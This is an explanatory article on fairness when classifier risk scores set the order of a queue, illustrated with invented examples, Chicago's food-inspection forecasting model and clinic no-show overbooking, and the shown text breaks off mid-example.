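# Fair ranking when a classifier's scores set the order of a queue

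## Why a fair classifier can produce an unfair queue

Fair ranking is machine learning research on how to order people, or the businesses and files they depend on, so that one group does not end up behind another without good reason. Most of the early work concerned search engines and recommendation systems, where a high position brings clicks. The same problem is easier to see in queues. For example, a health department with more restaurants to visit than inspectors to send has to put some restaurant last.

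Many agencies order their queues with a model trained for a slightly different job, which is to answer a yes-or-no question about each person, business or file. The question might be whether an inspection will find a serious violation or whether a patient will miss an appointment. The agency ignores the answer and takes the cases in order of their estimated probability of a yes. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) lists such uses in health care and in city services, where officials rank sites for repair or inspection by their risk of failure. Most fairness research has studied the yes-or-no answers instead. A model can pass the standard fairness tests for those answers and still leave one group waiting much longer than another, as an example with twenty invented cases can show.

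### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a rule that takes what an agency knows about a case, such as a restaurant's past violations and the age of its licence, and returns a yes or a no. It usually first computes a score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a yes. It then returns yes for every case whose score is above a fixed cut-off, called the threshold.

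The usual threshold is 0.5. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, justifies it on the grounds that the rule with the fewest errors returns yes exactly when the probability of a yes is above one half. This assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If a wasted visit matters little to the health department and a missed violation makes people ill, a lower threshold is better.

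A positive is a case whose true answer is yes, and a group's base rate is the share of its cases that are positives. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the classifier labels yes. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it labels yes. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either.

Scores are calibrated when, among cases with a score of p, a fraction p are positive. Calibration by group means that this holds within each group. Agencies often get it with almost no extra work, because ordinary training tends to produce it whenever the data reveal group membership directly or through other features. However, a model that gives every case its group's base rate is also perfectly calibrated, as Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, even though its scores can't distinguish one member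 of a group from another.

### The usual fairness tests

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that an institution could meet this requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also object that even a perfect classifier fails the requirement when base rates differ between groups.

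They proposed equalised odds instead. The true positive rate must be the same in every group, and so must the false positive rate. Equal opportunity is the looser version, which keeps only the condition on true positives. Write Ŷ for the classifier's answer, Y for the truth and G for the group, and equal opportunity between groups A and B is

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

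Equalised odds adds the same equation with Y = 0. A perfect classifier passes both.

Equalised odds has critics too. When base rates differ, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates in different groups, so forcing the rates to be equal makes the predictions worse for some people. *Classification* replies that when error rates are unequal, one group bears more of the harm from mistakes, and that an agency which has to report those rates has a reason to collect better data. This dispute doesn't affect the example that follows, which has equal base rates and passes every test above.

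### Twenty cases, two a day

Groups A and B have ten cases each.

| | Above the threshold of 0.5 | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.20 (five cases) |
| Group B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20 (five cases) |

Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups. Averaged over many such queues, A's high cases then contain 4 × 0.85 + 0.60 = 4.0 positives and its low cases contain 5 × 0.20 = 1.0. B's high cases contain 5 × 0.80 = 4.0 positives and its low cases also contain 1.0. Each group therefore has five positives in ten cases, a base rate of 50%. In each group, the classifier gives a yes to four of the five positives, a true positive rate of 80%, and to one of the five negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. Each group gets five yeses. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration by group all hold exactly.

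Now the agency drops the threshold's yes and no and serves the ten high cases in score order, two a day.

| Day | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.85) | A (0.85) |
| 2 | A (0.85) | A (0.85) |
| 3 | B (0.80) | B (0.80) |
| 4 | B (0.80) | B (0.80) |
| 5 | B (0.80) | A (0.60) |

Group A's cases wait 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 days, an average of 2.2. Group B's cases wait 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 days, an average of 3.8.

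To judge a schedule one needs tests that speak of days. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, a study of restaurant inspections in Chicago, got them by putting times where the classifier tests have rates. Demographic parity becomes equal average waiting time. Equal opportunity becomes equal detection time, the average number of days until the agency reaches a positive case. For group A one weights each wait by the chance that the case is positive:

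$$\frac{0.85\,(1+1+2+2) + 0.60 \times 5}{4.0} = \frac{8.1}{4.0} \approx 2.0 \text{ days.}$$

For group B all five chances are equal, so the detection time is the plain average, 3.8 days. The schedule fails both tests by a wide margin. If the agency continues through the ten low cases, it draws lots to order them because they all score 0.20. These cases fill days 6 to 10, and the two groups wait equally long for them on average. Over all twenty cases, the average wait is 5.1 days for group A and 5.9 days for group B, so including the low cases narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

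A's four leading cases are more likely to be positive, which gives an agency looking for positives a reason to go to them first, but the gain here is very small. A random order of the ten high cases would give both groups a detection time of 3.0 days. Sorting by score lowers the overall figure to 2.9 days, a gain of less than a tenth of a day per positive, but makes group B wait 1.6 days longer than group A. Group B doesn't have fewer positives to find, since the high cases average 0.80 in both groups. The only difference is that the model can separate four strong cases from a doubtful one in group A but can't make any such distinction in group B.

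The size of the score gap hardly matters, because the schedule depends only on the order of the scores. If B's five cases had scored 0.849 instead of 0.80, the schedule would be identical. If they had scored 0.851, B would go first and wait 1.8 days on average, with A at 4.2. A difference in the third decimal place can therefore decide which group waits longer, although no model estimates probabilities that precisely. The length of the waits depends on the backlog. With ten times as many cases in each group and the same two visits a day, the average waits for the high cases are 18 and 33 days.

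### A threshold for every day

A classifier can pass every test while the queue built on it fails badly, because a queue amounts to a series of thresholds, one for each day. Each evening, the cases already served are the ones that a classifier with a stricter threshold would have accepted. On the first evening, the agency has served 40% of A's high cases and none of B's. The shares are 80% and zero on the second evening, 80% and 40% on the third, and equal from the fourth. A case still waiting in the evening waits at least one more day, so the daily differences add up to the whole gap in average waiting time: 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.6 days. Testing the classifier at 0.5 amounts to comparing the groups on the fifth evening, when all ten high cases have been served and no difference remains.

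Often an agency reaches its capacity, the number of cases it can handle in a given period, before the fifth evening. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) states that an agency using risk scores can set the threshold by its ethical priorities when capacity is ample, but once capacity binds, the threshold rises to whatever level fills the available places. If the agency in the example can handle only four cases, the threshold lies between 0.80 and 0.85. Group A then gets all four places, which reach 68% of its positives, and Group B gets none. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) ran a simulation with capacity for 1% of a population, and the large majority of places went to the group whose predictions were more spread out.

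Limited capacity also means that one case can gain a place in a full queue only if another loses one. A classifier without a limit can give one more yes to group B and take nothing from group A. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) start from this difference in *Resource-Constrained Fairness* and treat positive decisions as a resource to share out. They applied a set of well-known methods for making classifiers fairer to a standard dataset for predicting income, and changed the share of people who got a yes. The difference between the groups' rates varied widely with that share. A method that looks good at its default threshold may look poor at the one the budget imposes.

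Hardt and colleagues had already given a condition for fairness at every threshold. If the score itself obeys equalised odds, meaning that positives have the same distribution of scores in each group and negatives do too, then so does every classifier made by cutting that score at a single threshold. A queue sorted by such a score, with ties broken at random, would have equal detection times. But when base rates differ, a score that does not predict perfectly cannot be calibrated in each group and also obey equalised odds. Petersen and colleagues conclude that risk scores should not have to obey equalised odds at all, since the requirement penalises a model for getting the risks right. They accept that sorting directly by a score they would call fair can still give an unfair order.

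Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, went the other way and built a measure and a repair. The measure takes the difference between two groups in some rate, say the share of yeses, at each threshold from 0 to 1, and averages it:

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\bigl|\gamma_A(\tau) - \gamma_B(\tau)\bigr|,$$

where γ is the rate and the threshold τ is uniform between 0 and 1. A value of zero for the share of yeses means that the two groups have identical score distributions, and a queue sorted by score then treats them alike on average. A small value means much less. In the twenty-case example the groups differ by 10 percentage points for thresholds between 0.60 and 0.80 and by 40 points between 0.80 and 0.85, so U = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. Anyone would take that for near-perfect parity. The stretch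 from 0.80 to 0.85 is a twentieth of the score scale, but the order of the first nine visits turns on it.

Their repair moves each score towards the average of the groups' scores at the same rank. If it is applied in full to the example, with a lottery to separate B's tied cases, each group has four cases at 0.825 and one at 0.70, and both groups wait 3.0 days on average. On two standard benchmarks, the method worked without a large loss of accuracy. But it worsens calibration. Of the cases now at 0.70, those from A are positive 60% of the time and those from B 80%, so an inspector who reads the score as a probability would be wrong about both. Petersen and colleagues suggest reporting the estimated risk and a separate recommended order, which seems sensible wherever staff see the scores.

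### Classifying, ranking and scheduling

Classifying means sorting cases into yes and no, ranking means putting them in order, and scheduling means giving each a date. Singh and colleagues noted that their own Chicago models are trained for classification and used for ranking, and that the ranking is then turned into a schedule. Each step can succeed or fail independently of the others.

Classification and ranking are related through probability estimates. *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2013) describes when a good solution to one of these three problems gives a good solution to another. Good probability estimates give a good classifier when cut at 0.5 and a good ranking when sorted. A good ranking also gives a good classifier and good probabilities, provided there is data to find the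 right cutoff and calibrate the scores. A good classifier alone need not give good probabilities. It may put nearly every case on the correct side of the cutoff but order the cases on each side badly.

The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Kallus and Zhou cite earlier work showing that the AUC can vary widely among classifiers with the same error rate. Computing it separately for each group does not reveal the unfair queue either, because each group's AUC compares its positives only with its own negatives, while the queue mixes the groups. In the twenty-case example, the AUC is 0.82 for group A and 0.80 for group B, close enough that few auditors would object.

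Scheduling introduces time and capacity, which create a fairness problem that better scores cannot remove. The usefulness of an order is a sum over cases, and each case contributes according to its probability and its place, so sorting by probability gives the best detection time. Fairness between groups also depends on who else is waiting, so it cannot be calculated as the same kind of sum. For example, a queue might have two identical cases from group A and two identical cases from group B, with one case handled each day. Any score that looks at one case at a time yields A, A, B, B or the reverse, with average waits of 1.5 days for one group and 3.5 for the other. The order A, B, B, A gives both groups an average wait of 2.5 days, but no fixed score for each kind of case can produce it. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) proved more generally that scoring and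 sorting cannot reach every optimal trade-off between usefulness and fairness, even when the scores include a random element. Their result covers the position values common in search.

### Other ways a queue goes wrong

The twenty cases assume favorable conditions, including unbiased measurement and a queue that runs only once. In practice, scores can depend on who did the measuring. In Chicago, some inspectors cited critical violations far more often than others, and the model moved the restaurants they had inspected forward. Being at the front of the queue can also be a burden, as in a tax audit, and then the group with the higher scores has reason to complain. The model can predict the wrong target, in which case, as *Classification* warns, equal error rates don't help. Predictions can be less certain for one group, which keeps its scores away from the extremes and its members out of the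 first places, as Petersen and colleagues found in depression risk scores built on national registry data. Finally, the queue can form again every few months, so that the same group loses a little each time and no test of a single order detects it.

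## Restaurant inspections in Chicago

The Chicago Department of Public Health must inspect more than 15,000 food businesses, and in the mid-2010s it had about three dozen inspectors. Roughly 15% of routine inspections found a critical violation, a breach of the food code that poses an immediate health hazard, such as food kept at the wrong temperature. For years the department worked through the full list of businesses and tried to reach each one by its deadline, according to CityLab's *Chicago Is Predicting Food Safety Violations. Why Aren't Other Cities?* (2016). This method ignored which kitchens were likely to be dangerous. In 2015 the department began using a classifier's scores to order its visits. The city also published the code and the training data, so outsiders could test both the model and the queue.

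### How the city built the model

Tom Schenk, the city's chief data officer, led the project with the health department, a local organisation called Civic Consulting Alliance and data scientists from the insurer Allstate, who worked for free. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting*, the team began by interviewing inspectors. It then looked for predictors in inspection reports, weather records, crime data and calls to 311, the city's line for complaints and service requests. Schenk, Leynes and colleagues described the result in a 2015 technical report, *Forecasting Restaurants with Critical Violations in Chicago*.

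The model's developers trained it on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, 14.1% of which found at least one critical violation. They left out inspections that followed a complaint, because complaints can carry the public's prejudices. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019), the first independent study of the project, mentions research from another area in which residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. The food code listed 14 kinds of critical violation, from missing hand-washing facilities to rodents. The model predicts only whether the inspector will cite at least one of them.

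It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{16}x_{16}.$$

Here p is the estimated probability of a critical violation and p/(1 − p) is the odds. Raising a feature x by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of its coefficient b. Ten of the sixteen features describe the business and its surroundings:

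- whether the last inspection found a critical violation, and whether it found a serious one, the next level down
- the time since that inspection
- whether the business had held its licence for more than four years
- whether it had licences for alcohol and for tobacco
- the day's high temperature
- recent burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for new garbage carts nearby

The other six features identify the inspector.

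### The simulated pilot

In September and October 2014, the department inspected 1,637 businesses following its usual procedure. The city's analysts scored those businesses afterwards and worked out what would have happened if the visits had run in score order. They changed only the dates, keeping the number of visits on each day and the inspector for each visit the same. For example, if the department had made 30 visits on the first day, the analysts moved the 30 highest-scoring businesses to that day, the next highest to the day after, and so on.

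The inspectors found critical violations at 258 businesses, 141 of them (55%) in the first half of the period. If they had visited the businesses in order of the classifier's scores, they would have found 178 (69%) in the first half. They would have found the violations seven and a half days sooner on average, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. The total would still have been 258, because only the dates of the visits would have changed.

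The seven-day gain is an average over large shifts, both earlier and later. Kannan and colleagues report a mean of 7.4 days and a standard deviation of 25 days. They note that ordering inspections by score moved some businesses with violations to a later date than their real one. Given the wide spread, there were probably many such businesses.

The calculation also assumes that a violation an inspector found in late October would already have been there in early September. This is doubtful for the most common kinds of violation. Kannan and colleagues found that two temperature-related violations were more frequent in summer, and the link held in 8,783 inspections at 51 restaurant chains when they controlled for the chain. The city similarly warns users of its public dataset, *Food Inspections*, that what an inspector reports on one day may not match what someone would find on another.

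### Use since 2015

The department was using the model daily by February 2015. In an article quoted in the Daily Parker's blog post *Chicago leads in predicting food safety violations* (2016), the department's Raed Mansour explains that managers still handed out the assignments but now based the schedules on the algorithm. Kannan and colleagues add that the department's Director of Food Protection weighed the scores against expert knowledge and practical limits. The City of Chicago's official announcement, *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015), describes using the scores more narrowly than the simulation did, to set priorities among businesses already in the highest risk category. The real queue therefore never followed the scores as strictly as the simulated one did.

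Nobody has shown that inspectors found problems seven days earlier in practice, as they did in the simulation. Kannan and colleagues looked for evidence of earlier detection in 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint inspections between 2010 and mid-2018. They reasoned that if inspectors were catching problems earlier, customers would have less to complain about, so the share of violations found in complaint inspections should stay the same or fall. Instead, the share rose after 2015 in both kinds of inspection. Department staff told them that changes to the programme, made after feedback from the state health department, could explain the rise.

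It is unclear whether the city still uses the model. In July 2018 Chicago adopted a new food code with a different structure of violations, so the outcome the model had learned to predict no longer existed in the same form. Kannan and colleagues still described the model as the incumbent policy in 2019. The city last changed the model's public source code in April of that year, according to a record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The Pacific Research Institute's *Freedom v. efficiency* says the city still uses the system and added AI to it in 2023, but it gives no source and describes the 2014 test as a contest between two teams of inspectors, which never took place. Mao and Perrault (2025), in *Restless Multi-armed Bandits under Frequency and Window Constraints for Public Service Inspections*, report that the department gives each business a yearly window for its inspection,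 and they represent the status quo with random windows and a scheduler that ignores risk. The firm evidence of use therefore covers 2015 to 2019. The original model is probably not running unchanged today, but the department doesn't seem to have announced that it stopped using it.

### The inspector's weight in the score

To protect the inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six groups by how often they cite critical violations and named the groups after Chicago's train lines. Citation rates differ greatly between the groups. According to Kannan and colleagues, the version of the model that the department ran had a separate feature for each inspector.

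| Inspector group | Inspections with a critical violation | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.8% | 1.555 | 4.7 |
| Blue | 25.5% | 0.950 | 2.6 |
| Orange | 13.8% | 0.202 | 1.2 |
| Green | 9.7% | −0.244 | 0.78 |
| Yellow | 5.9% | −0.697 | 0.50 |
| Brown | 2.5% | −1.306 | 0.27 |

Changing the inspector from Brown to Purple, with everything else about the restaurant the same, multiplies the estimated odds of a critical violation by

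$$e^{1.555-(-1.306)} = e^{2.861} \approx 17.5.$$

A critical violation at the last inspection multiplies the odds of finding one at the next by about 1.35, based on the coefficient of 0.302 in Singh and colleagues. Kannan and colleagues swap the coefficients for past critical and past serious violations, which would make the figure 1.53. In either version, the inspector affects the odds far more than the restaurant's record does.

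A restaurant's own features can hardly make up the difference. If a Brown restaurant has both kinds of past violation, holds both extra licences and has been in business for less than four years, every yes-or-no feature counts against it, and together these add 1.475 to its total. A Purple restaurant with none of these features still has odds four times as high, if the weather, the neighbourhood and the time since the last visit are the same.

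The model's differences between inspectors are consistent with the raw records, in which the odds of a critical citation are about 27 times as high with a Purple inspector as with a Brown one. The score is a reasonable forecast of what the inspector will write down. It becomes a problem when the department treats it as a measure of the kitchen and uses it to decide which restaurants to inspect first.

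The two independent studies disagree about which inspector the feature refers to. Singh and colleagues take it to be the one who makes the current visit, and the city's own list of predictors includes "Inspector assigned". Kannan and colleagues take it to be the one who made the previous visit. If they are right, a restaurant can move up by hundreds of places because of who inspected it a year earlier. In the test data, all 99 businesses whose last inspector was Purple ranked in the first 234 of 1,637 places, and 43 of them received a critical citation. Kannan and colleagues object that this treats compliant and non-compliant businesses alike. They recommended that the city drop the feature because restaurants have no say in who inspects them.

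### Strict inspectors or worse kitchens

The gap might exist because purple inspectors work in areas where the kitchens are worse. Kannan and colleagues could not rule this out, though they cite research from other places that suggests the inspectors themselves cause such gaps. For example, a study of 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee found large differences among 190 inspectors who had each done at least 100.

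Singh and colleagues had a better test, because inspectors from more than one group had visited most of the businesses during the four years. They took pairs of inspections at the same restaurant and counted how often one inspector found a critical violation and the other did not. Often a Brown inspector found no violation and a Purple inspector found one at the next visit. It was much rarer for a Brown inspector to find a violation and a Purple inspector to find none at the next visit. The same gradient appeared across all six groups.

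They also checked that the restaurants with several kinds of inspector weren't unusual. At those restaurants, Purple inspectors cited critical violations in 40.2% of inspections and Brown inspectors in 2.5%, almost exactly their overall rates. Although this was not a randomised experiment, the inspectors are a much more likely cause of the pattern than changes in the kitchens between visits. To produce the pattern, kitchens would have to get worse whenever a stricter inspector was due next.

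### Waiting times across the city

Kannan and colleagues were concerned about fairness to the restaurants, for which an early visit can mean an early citation. Singh and colleagues considered the customers who live nearby. These customers benefit from an early visit because fewer people eat at a restaurant before an inspector finds a hazard. Singh and colleagues applied the two tests from the twenty-case example to regions of the city, which require equal average inspection time and equal detection time across regions.

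They gave more weight to detection time because the system's purpose is to find violations. They also wanted more evidence than two months of 2014 could give, so they divided the data into 19 periods of 60 days, dropped three that lacked inspections for the full 60 days, and averaged the results over the remaining 16.

Under the department's actual inspection order, detection times in all nine regions of the city were close to the overall average. Sorting by score made four regions faster than average and five slower, two of them by at least ten days, which is more than the seven days the model gained for the city as a whole. Inspection times followed the same pattern, so much of the advantage came from moving whole regions forward, and less came from picking out the dangerous kitchens within each region.

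The inspectors' territories explain this. Of the Purple group's 1,277 inspections, 98% were in the central, North and Far North areas, and none were in the Northwest or the Southwest. The Brown group did 80% of its inspections in the Southwest, West, Northwest and Far Southwest. When Singh and colleagues split the schedule by inspector group instead of region, the groups' average inspection times were in the same order as their citation rates, with Purple first and Brown last.

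Singh and colleagues found much smaller differences between racial groups than between regions, although Chicago's segregation had led them to expect that the regional gap would produce a racial one. They used census data on the blocks around each restaurant to weight its detection time by the share of each group living there. Under the city's model, detection came slightly earlier in areas with many White or Black residents and later in Hispanic areas. By income, people earning under $15,000 benefited least and those earning over $90,000 most, but the errors were too large to support a conclusion. Singh and colleagues treat both the racial and income findings as null results.

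I wouldn't take that as a clean bill of health, and neither do they.

The method assumes that a restaurant's customers are the people who live around it. It spreads each restaurant's delay over everyone on the surrounding blocks, which tends to blur differences between groups. Singh and colleagues leave open whether the schedule was fair by race and income or whether their measure was too crude to detect a problem.

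### Four retrained models

If a feature causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to train a new model without its influence. Singh and colleagues tried four versions of this, each time sorting the inspections by the new scores and measuring the detection times again.

The simplest remedy was to delete the inspector features and retrain the model. The gaps between inspector groups shrank, but Purple restaurants still came first and Brown restaurants last, and the regions showed no clear improvement. The remaining features are correlated with the inspector, so the inspector still affects the scores indirectly. Past critical violations are a likely source of this effect, since strict inspectors are far more likely to record them. The other features do little to offset it. Kannan and colleagues point out that the model contains nothing about how a kitchen handles food, and they suggest adding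 the kitchen's main ingredients, whether it keeps food on display and when pest control last came.

The next model, from Zafar and colleagues, keeps logistic regression but adds a constraint. Write s for a restaurant's weighted total, which measures how far it lies from the classifier's cut-off, and let z be 1 if its inspector belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise. Training must then satisfy

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,s_i\right| \le c$$

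for every group. With a small c, the average total is nearly the same inside the group as outside it. Singh and colleagues tried five values of c and kept 0.001, which gave the fairest schedule. It brought the Brown group's detection time to the overall average and helped the regions that had been waiting longest. The North and Far North, which had gained most from the city's model, were now slightly slower than average. But the constraint only equalises averages. Two groups can have the same average total and still differ in how many restaurants they have near the top, as groups A and B did in the twenty-case example.

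A method from Rezaei and colleagues builds in equal opportunity and trains against an adversary that can shift the data slightly, so that the result doesn't depend too closely on one sample. It accepts only two groups, so Singh and colleagues merged Purple, Blue and Orange into one and Green, Yellow and Brown into the other. The resulting schedule was less fair to the inspector groups than the Zafar version, which they attribute partly to the merging. Once Purple and Orange count as one group, the fairness constraint doesn't prevent the model from delaying Orange restaurants in favour of Purple ones.

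The last model, from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, needs no list of groups. It mixes several classifiers at random so that every possible group gets an expected benefit proportional to what its own best classifier would give it. Singh and colleagues turned the mixture into a score by adding the weights of the classifiers that predict a critical violation. The resulting schedule resembled the Zafar schedule. Both were much fairer than the city's model but still left substantial differences between regions.

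### Two changes to the schedule

Singh and colleagues also left the city's model unchanged and altered how the department would use it. In one option, the analyst hides the inspector during scoring by setting all six inspector features to zero, sorts the restaurants by the resulting scores, and assigns inspectors later. This differs from deleting the features before training because the original model's inspector features already account for much of the inspectors' influence, so the other coefficients are less likely to act as proxies for it. Even so, the detection times were similar to those of the Krishnaswamy model, with Purple still first and Brown still last.

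The other option is to give each inspector a list of restaurants and use the scores only to order that list. The public data identify groups of inspectors rather than individuals, so Singh and colleagues sorted the restaurants by score within each of the six groups. They kept each group's actual number of inspections per day.

An invented example shows the difference. A strict inspector and a lenient one each have three restaurants, and there are two visits a day. The numbers are the scores.

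| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common list | strict 0.50, strict 0.40 | strict 0.30, lenient 0.06 | lenient 0.04, lenient 0.02 |
| A list for each inspector | strict 0.50, lenient 0.06 | strict 0.40, lenient 0.04 | strict 0.30, lenient 0.02 |

With one common list, the strict inspector's restaurants wait 1.3 days on average and the lenient inspector's wait 2.7. With separate lists, both groups wait 2.0 days. If the scores are accurate, separate lists change the detection time from 1.3 to 1.8 days for the strict inspector's restaurants and from 2.5 to 1.7 days for the lenient inspector's.

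In the Chicago data, sorting within groups made the differences between the Purple and Brown groups negligible and closed the gap between the North and Northwest sides. It worked better than retraining because it controls the inspection dates directly. Each group keeps its places in the old schedule, so its average inspection time can't change, whatever the scores are. Retraining only brings the groups' scores closer together, and sorting can turn a small remaining difference in scores into a large difference in waiting time. The regional gap closed too because it had come from the inspectors.

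The inspector's coefficient adds the same amount to the total of every restaurant in a group, so it does not affect their order within the group. Hiding the inspector and sorting within groups therefore put restaurants from the same group in the same order, and differ only in how they interleave the groups.

### What the fairer schedules cost

Singh and colleagues measured efficiency by the average detection time over the whole city, μ. For unfairness they added up how far each group's detection time lies from that average:

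$$d = \sum_i |\mu_i - \mu|.$$

The city's model was the fastest schedule and the least fair to the inspector groups, and the department's original order was at the other extreme on both measures. The two changes to the schedule lay between them, and neither was clearly better than the other. Both were on or near the Pareto frontier, the set of schedules that no other schedule or mixture of schedules beats on both speed and fairness.

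The retrained models did worse in this comparison. Some came near the frontier when the groups were inspectors, but all were far from it when the groups were regions. Loosening the constraint in the Zafar model changed its speed a lot and its fairness only a little, until the model matched the one without inspector features. The comparison used the settings that gave the fairest results for the Zafar and Rezaei models, so it did not put those two at a disadvantage.

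### Too few inspectors

Some of the speed the city model showed in simulation may not have been achievable in practice. The simulation kept the inspector attached to each visit but let any visit move to any day. Singh and colleagues ask what the other inspectors would do if the Purple inspectors' visits all came first, and what the Purple inspectors would do afterwards. The department could reassign some visits, but the results might then change because the inspector largely determines the result. The simulation also ignores travel time. Sorting within groups avoids most of these problems because each group's daily workload stays the same, though travel remains a problem. Hiding the inspector from the model also helps, because managers can set the order first and then see who is free.

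Chicago has also missed many required inspections. PBS's *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media* reports that a 2012 state review found the city out of compliance with inspection requirements. A 2016 audit by the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General covers 2015, the model's first year in use. That year, 43.9% of high-risk businesses, such as restaurants, got the two inspections the law required annually. Of the medium-risk businesses, 80.1% got their one required inspection, while 24.8% of low-risk businesses got the one required every two years. The inspector general called for 56 more inspectors. The department had 38, and a follow-up audit recorded that the city thought it could hire 20 more, according to CBS News.

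The simulation reordered visits that had all taken place, so a low rank could at worst delay a restaurant's inspection by some weeks. With capacity as short as these figures indicate, a restaurant that is repeatedly ranked low could miss a required inspection altogether. The shortage also weakens an argument by Kannan and colleagues, who thought the model carried a lower risk of feedback loops, in which predictions shape the data that later confirm them, because the department eventually inspects every business. The department fell far short of that standard in 2015.

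### What a citation measures

The exercise measures critical citations, but its purpose is to prevent illness. Research on the link between citations and illness is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite a Seattle-area study that found restaurants with worse inspection scores were more likely to have outbreaks, and a Miami-Dade County study that found no correlation.

Inspectors also have discretion. One who finds a warm refrigerator can write a critical violation, or explain the problem and stay until the owner fixes it. A low citation rate therefore doesn't prove that an inspector misses violations. Singh and colleagues suspect that some restaurants with a clean report from a Brown inspector deserve more scrutiny than many with a critical violation from a Purple one. If so, some of the apparent speed of the city's model isn't a real improvement, because it comes from moving up visits by inspectors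 who write more citations.

Suppose that, among the six invented restaurants, the lenient inspector's three are really as dangerous as the strict inspector's, with true risks of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, and that the lenient inspector just writes fewer citations. Measured by citations, the common list has a detection time of 1.4 days, against 1.8 for separate lists. Measured by real hazards, the common list takes 1.9 days and separate lists take 1.8, so separate lists protect the public slightly better. How far this holds in Chicago depends on how much of the difference between inspectors comes from strictness, and the repeat visits suggest that most of it does.

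Kannan and colleagues distrust the citation rate for other reasons too. A rising rate could mean that inspectors are finding more of the hazards or that inspections are failing to prevent them. An inspector who notices that a restaurant has come up early may guess why and look harder, which would make the prediction come true. The rate is also misleading for comparing programmes of different sizes. Chicago tried a system called FINDER, which used the searches and locations of Google users with symptoms of food poisoning to flag restaurants. In the winter of 2016–17, 52.3% of its inspections found a critical violation, compared with 22.7% of routine ones. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, while the routine programme carried out 9,495 and could not choose only the worst cases.

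Singh and colleagues propose work on the classifier's scores, the ranking made from them, and the resulting schedule. A model could estimate the probability of a violation independently of the inspector, much as search companies adjust their predictions of clicks on advertisements. The ranking could use fair-ranking methods, such as limits on each group's exposure. The department could also consider fairness when assigning inspectors, instead of only reordering the visits. The schedule should also account for recurring inspections, which neither their own analysis nor the city's did.

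## Medical appointments and predicted no-shows

When a clinic predicts missed appointments and overbooks, a high score gets a patient a worse slot, whereas in Chicago a high score moved a restaurant forward in the queue. The positives here are patients who miss their appointments, so a bad slot doesn't affect them. It harms the patients with high scores who come anyway.

Clinics have good reason to predict no-shows, which occur at rates of 12% to 30% in primary care, according to figures cited in *The Impact of Probabilistic Classifiers on Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows* (Samorani and Harris, 2019). An absence can leave a doctor idle, so many clinics overbook, giving more than one patient the same time because they expect somebody to be absent. Clinics that overbook usually book two patients into one slot after identifying one of them as likely to be absent, according to Geisinger's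 *Using machine learning to predict no-shows and late cancellations* (2020).

### How a clinic overbooks

The clinic first trains a classifier on past appointments and uses it to estimate each patient's probability of not coming. A second program then looks for the assignment of patients to slots with the lowest expected cost:

$$C = \omega W + \tau O + \gamma I.$$

W is the total time patients wait past their appointment times, O is the doctor's overtime and I is the doctor's idle time. The weights ω, τ and γ set how much a minute of each matters to the clinic.

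Samorani and Harris leave out idle time and find the expected cost by going through every possible combination of patients who show up. With six patients there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. For each one, the program steps through the session slot by slot. The doctor sees one patient, anyone left over waits for the next slot, and anyone still there after the last slot adds to the overtime. The program then averages the costs, weighting each combination by its probability.

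In an example with six patients and four slots, the no-show probabilities range from 1% to 80%. A schedule that treats all six patients as average has a cost of 7.87 units, while one that uses their individual probabilities has a cost of 5.30, a third less. The second schedule puts the patient with the 80% risk in the same slot as a patient with a 10% risk, so it doesn't simply sort patients by score.

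The program uses the probabilities themselves, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Samorani and Harris compared two prediction methods on 108,515 appointments at a primary care clinic. One had a slightly higher AUC, but the other had a better Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a no-show, 0 otherwise). Schedule costs followed the Brier score more closely than the AUC. A clinic therefore has a financial reason to resist any fairness adjustment that makes its probabilities less accurate.

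### Four patients and three slots

To see who waits, suppose group A has two patients who each come with probability 0.9, and group B has two who each come with probability 0.6. The clinic has half-hour slots at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00. Patients who come arrive on time, and each visit takes exactly half an hour. The clinic counts a minute of one patient's waiting as 1, a minute of idle time as 3 and a minute of overtime as 5.

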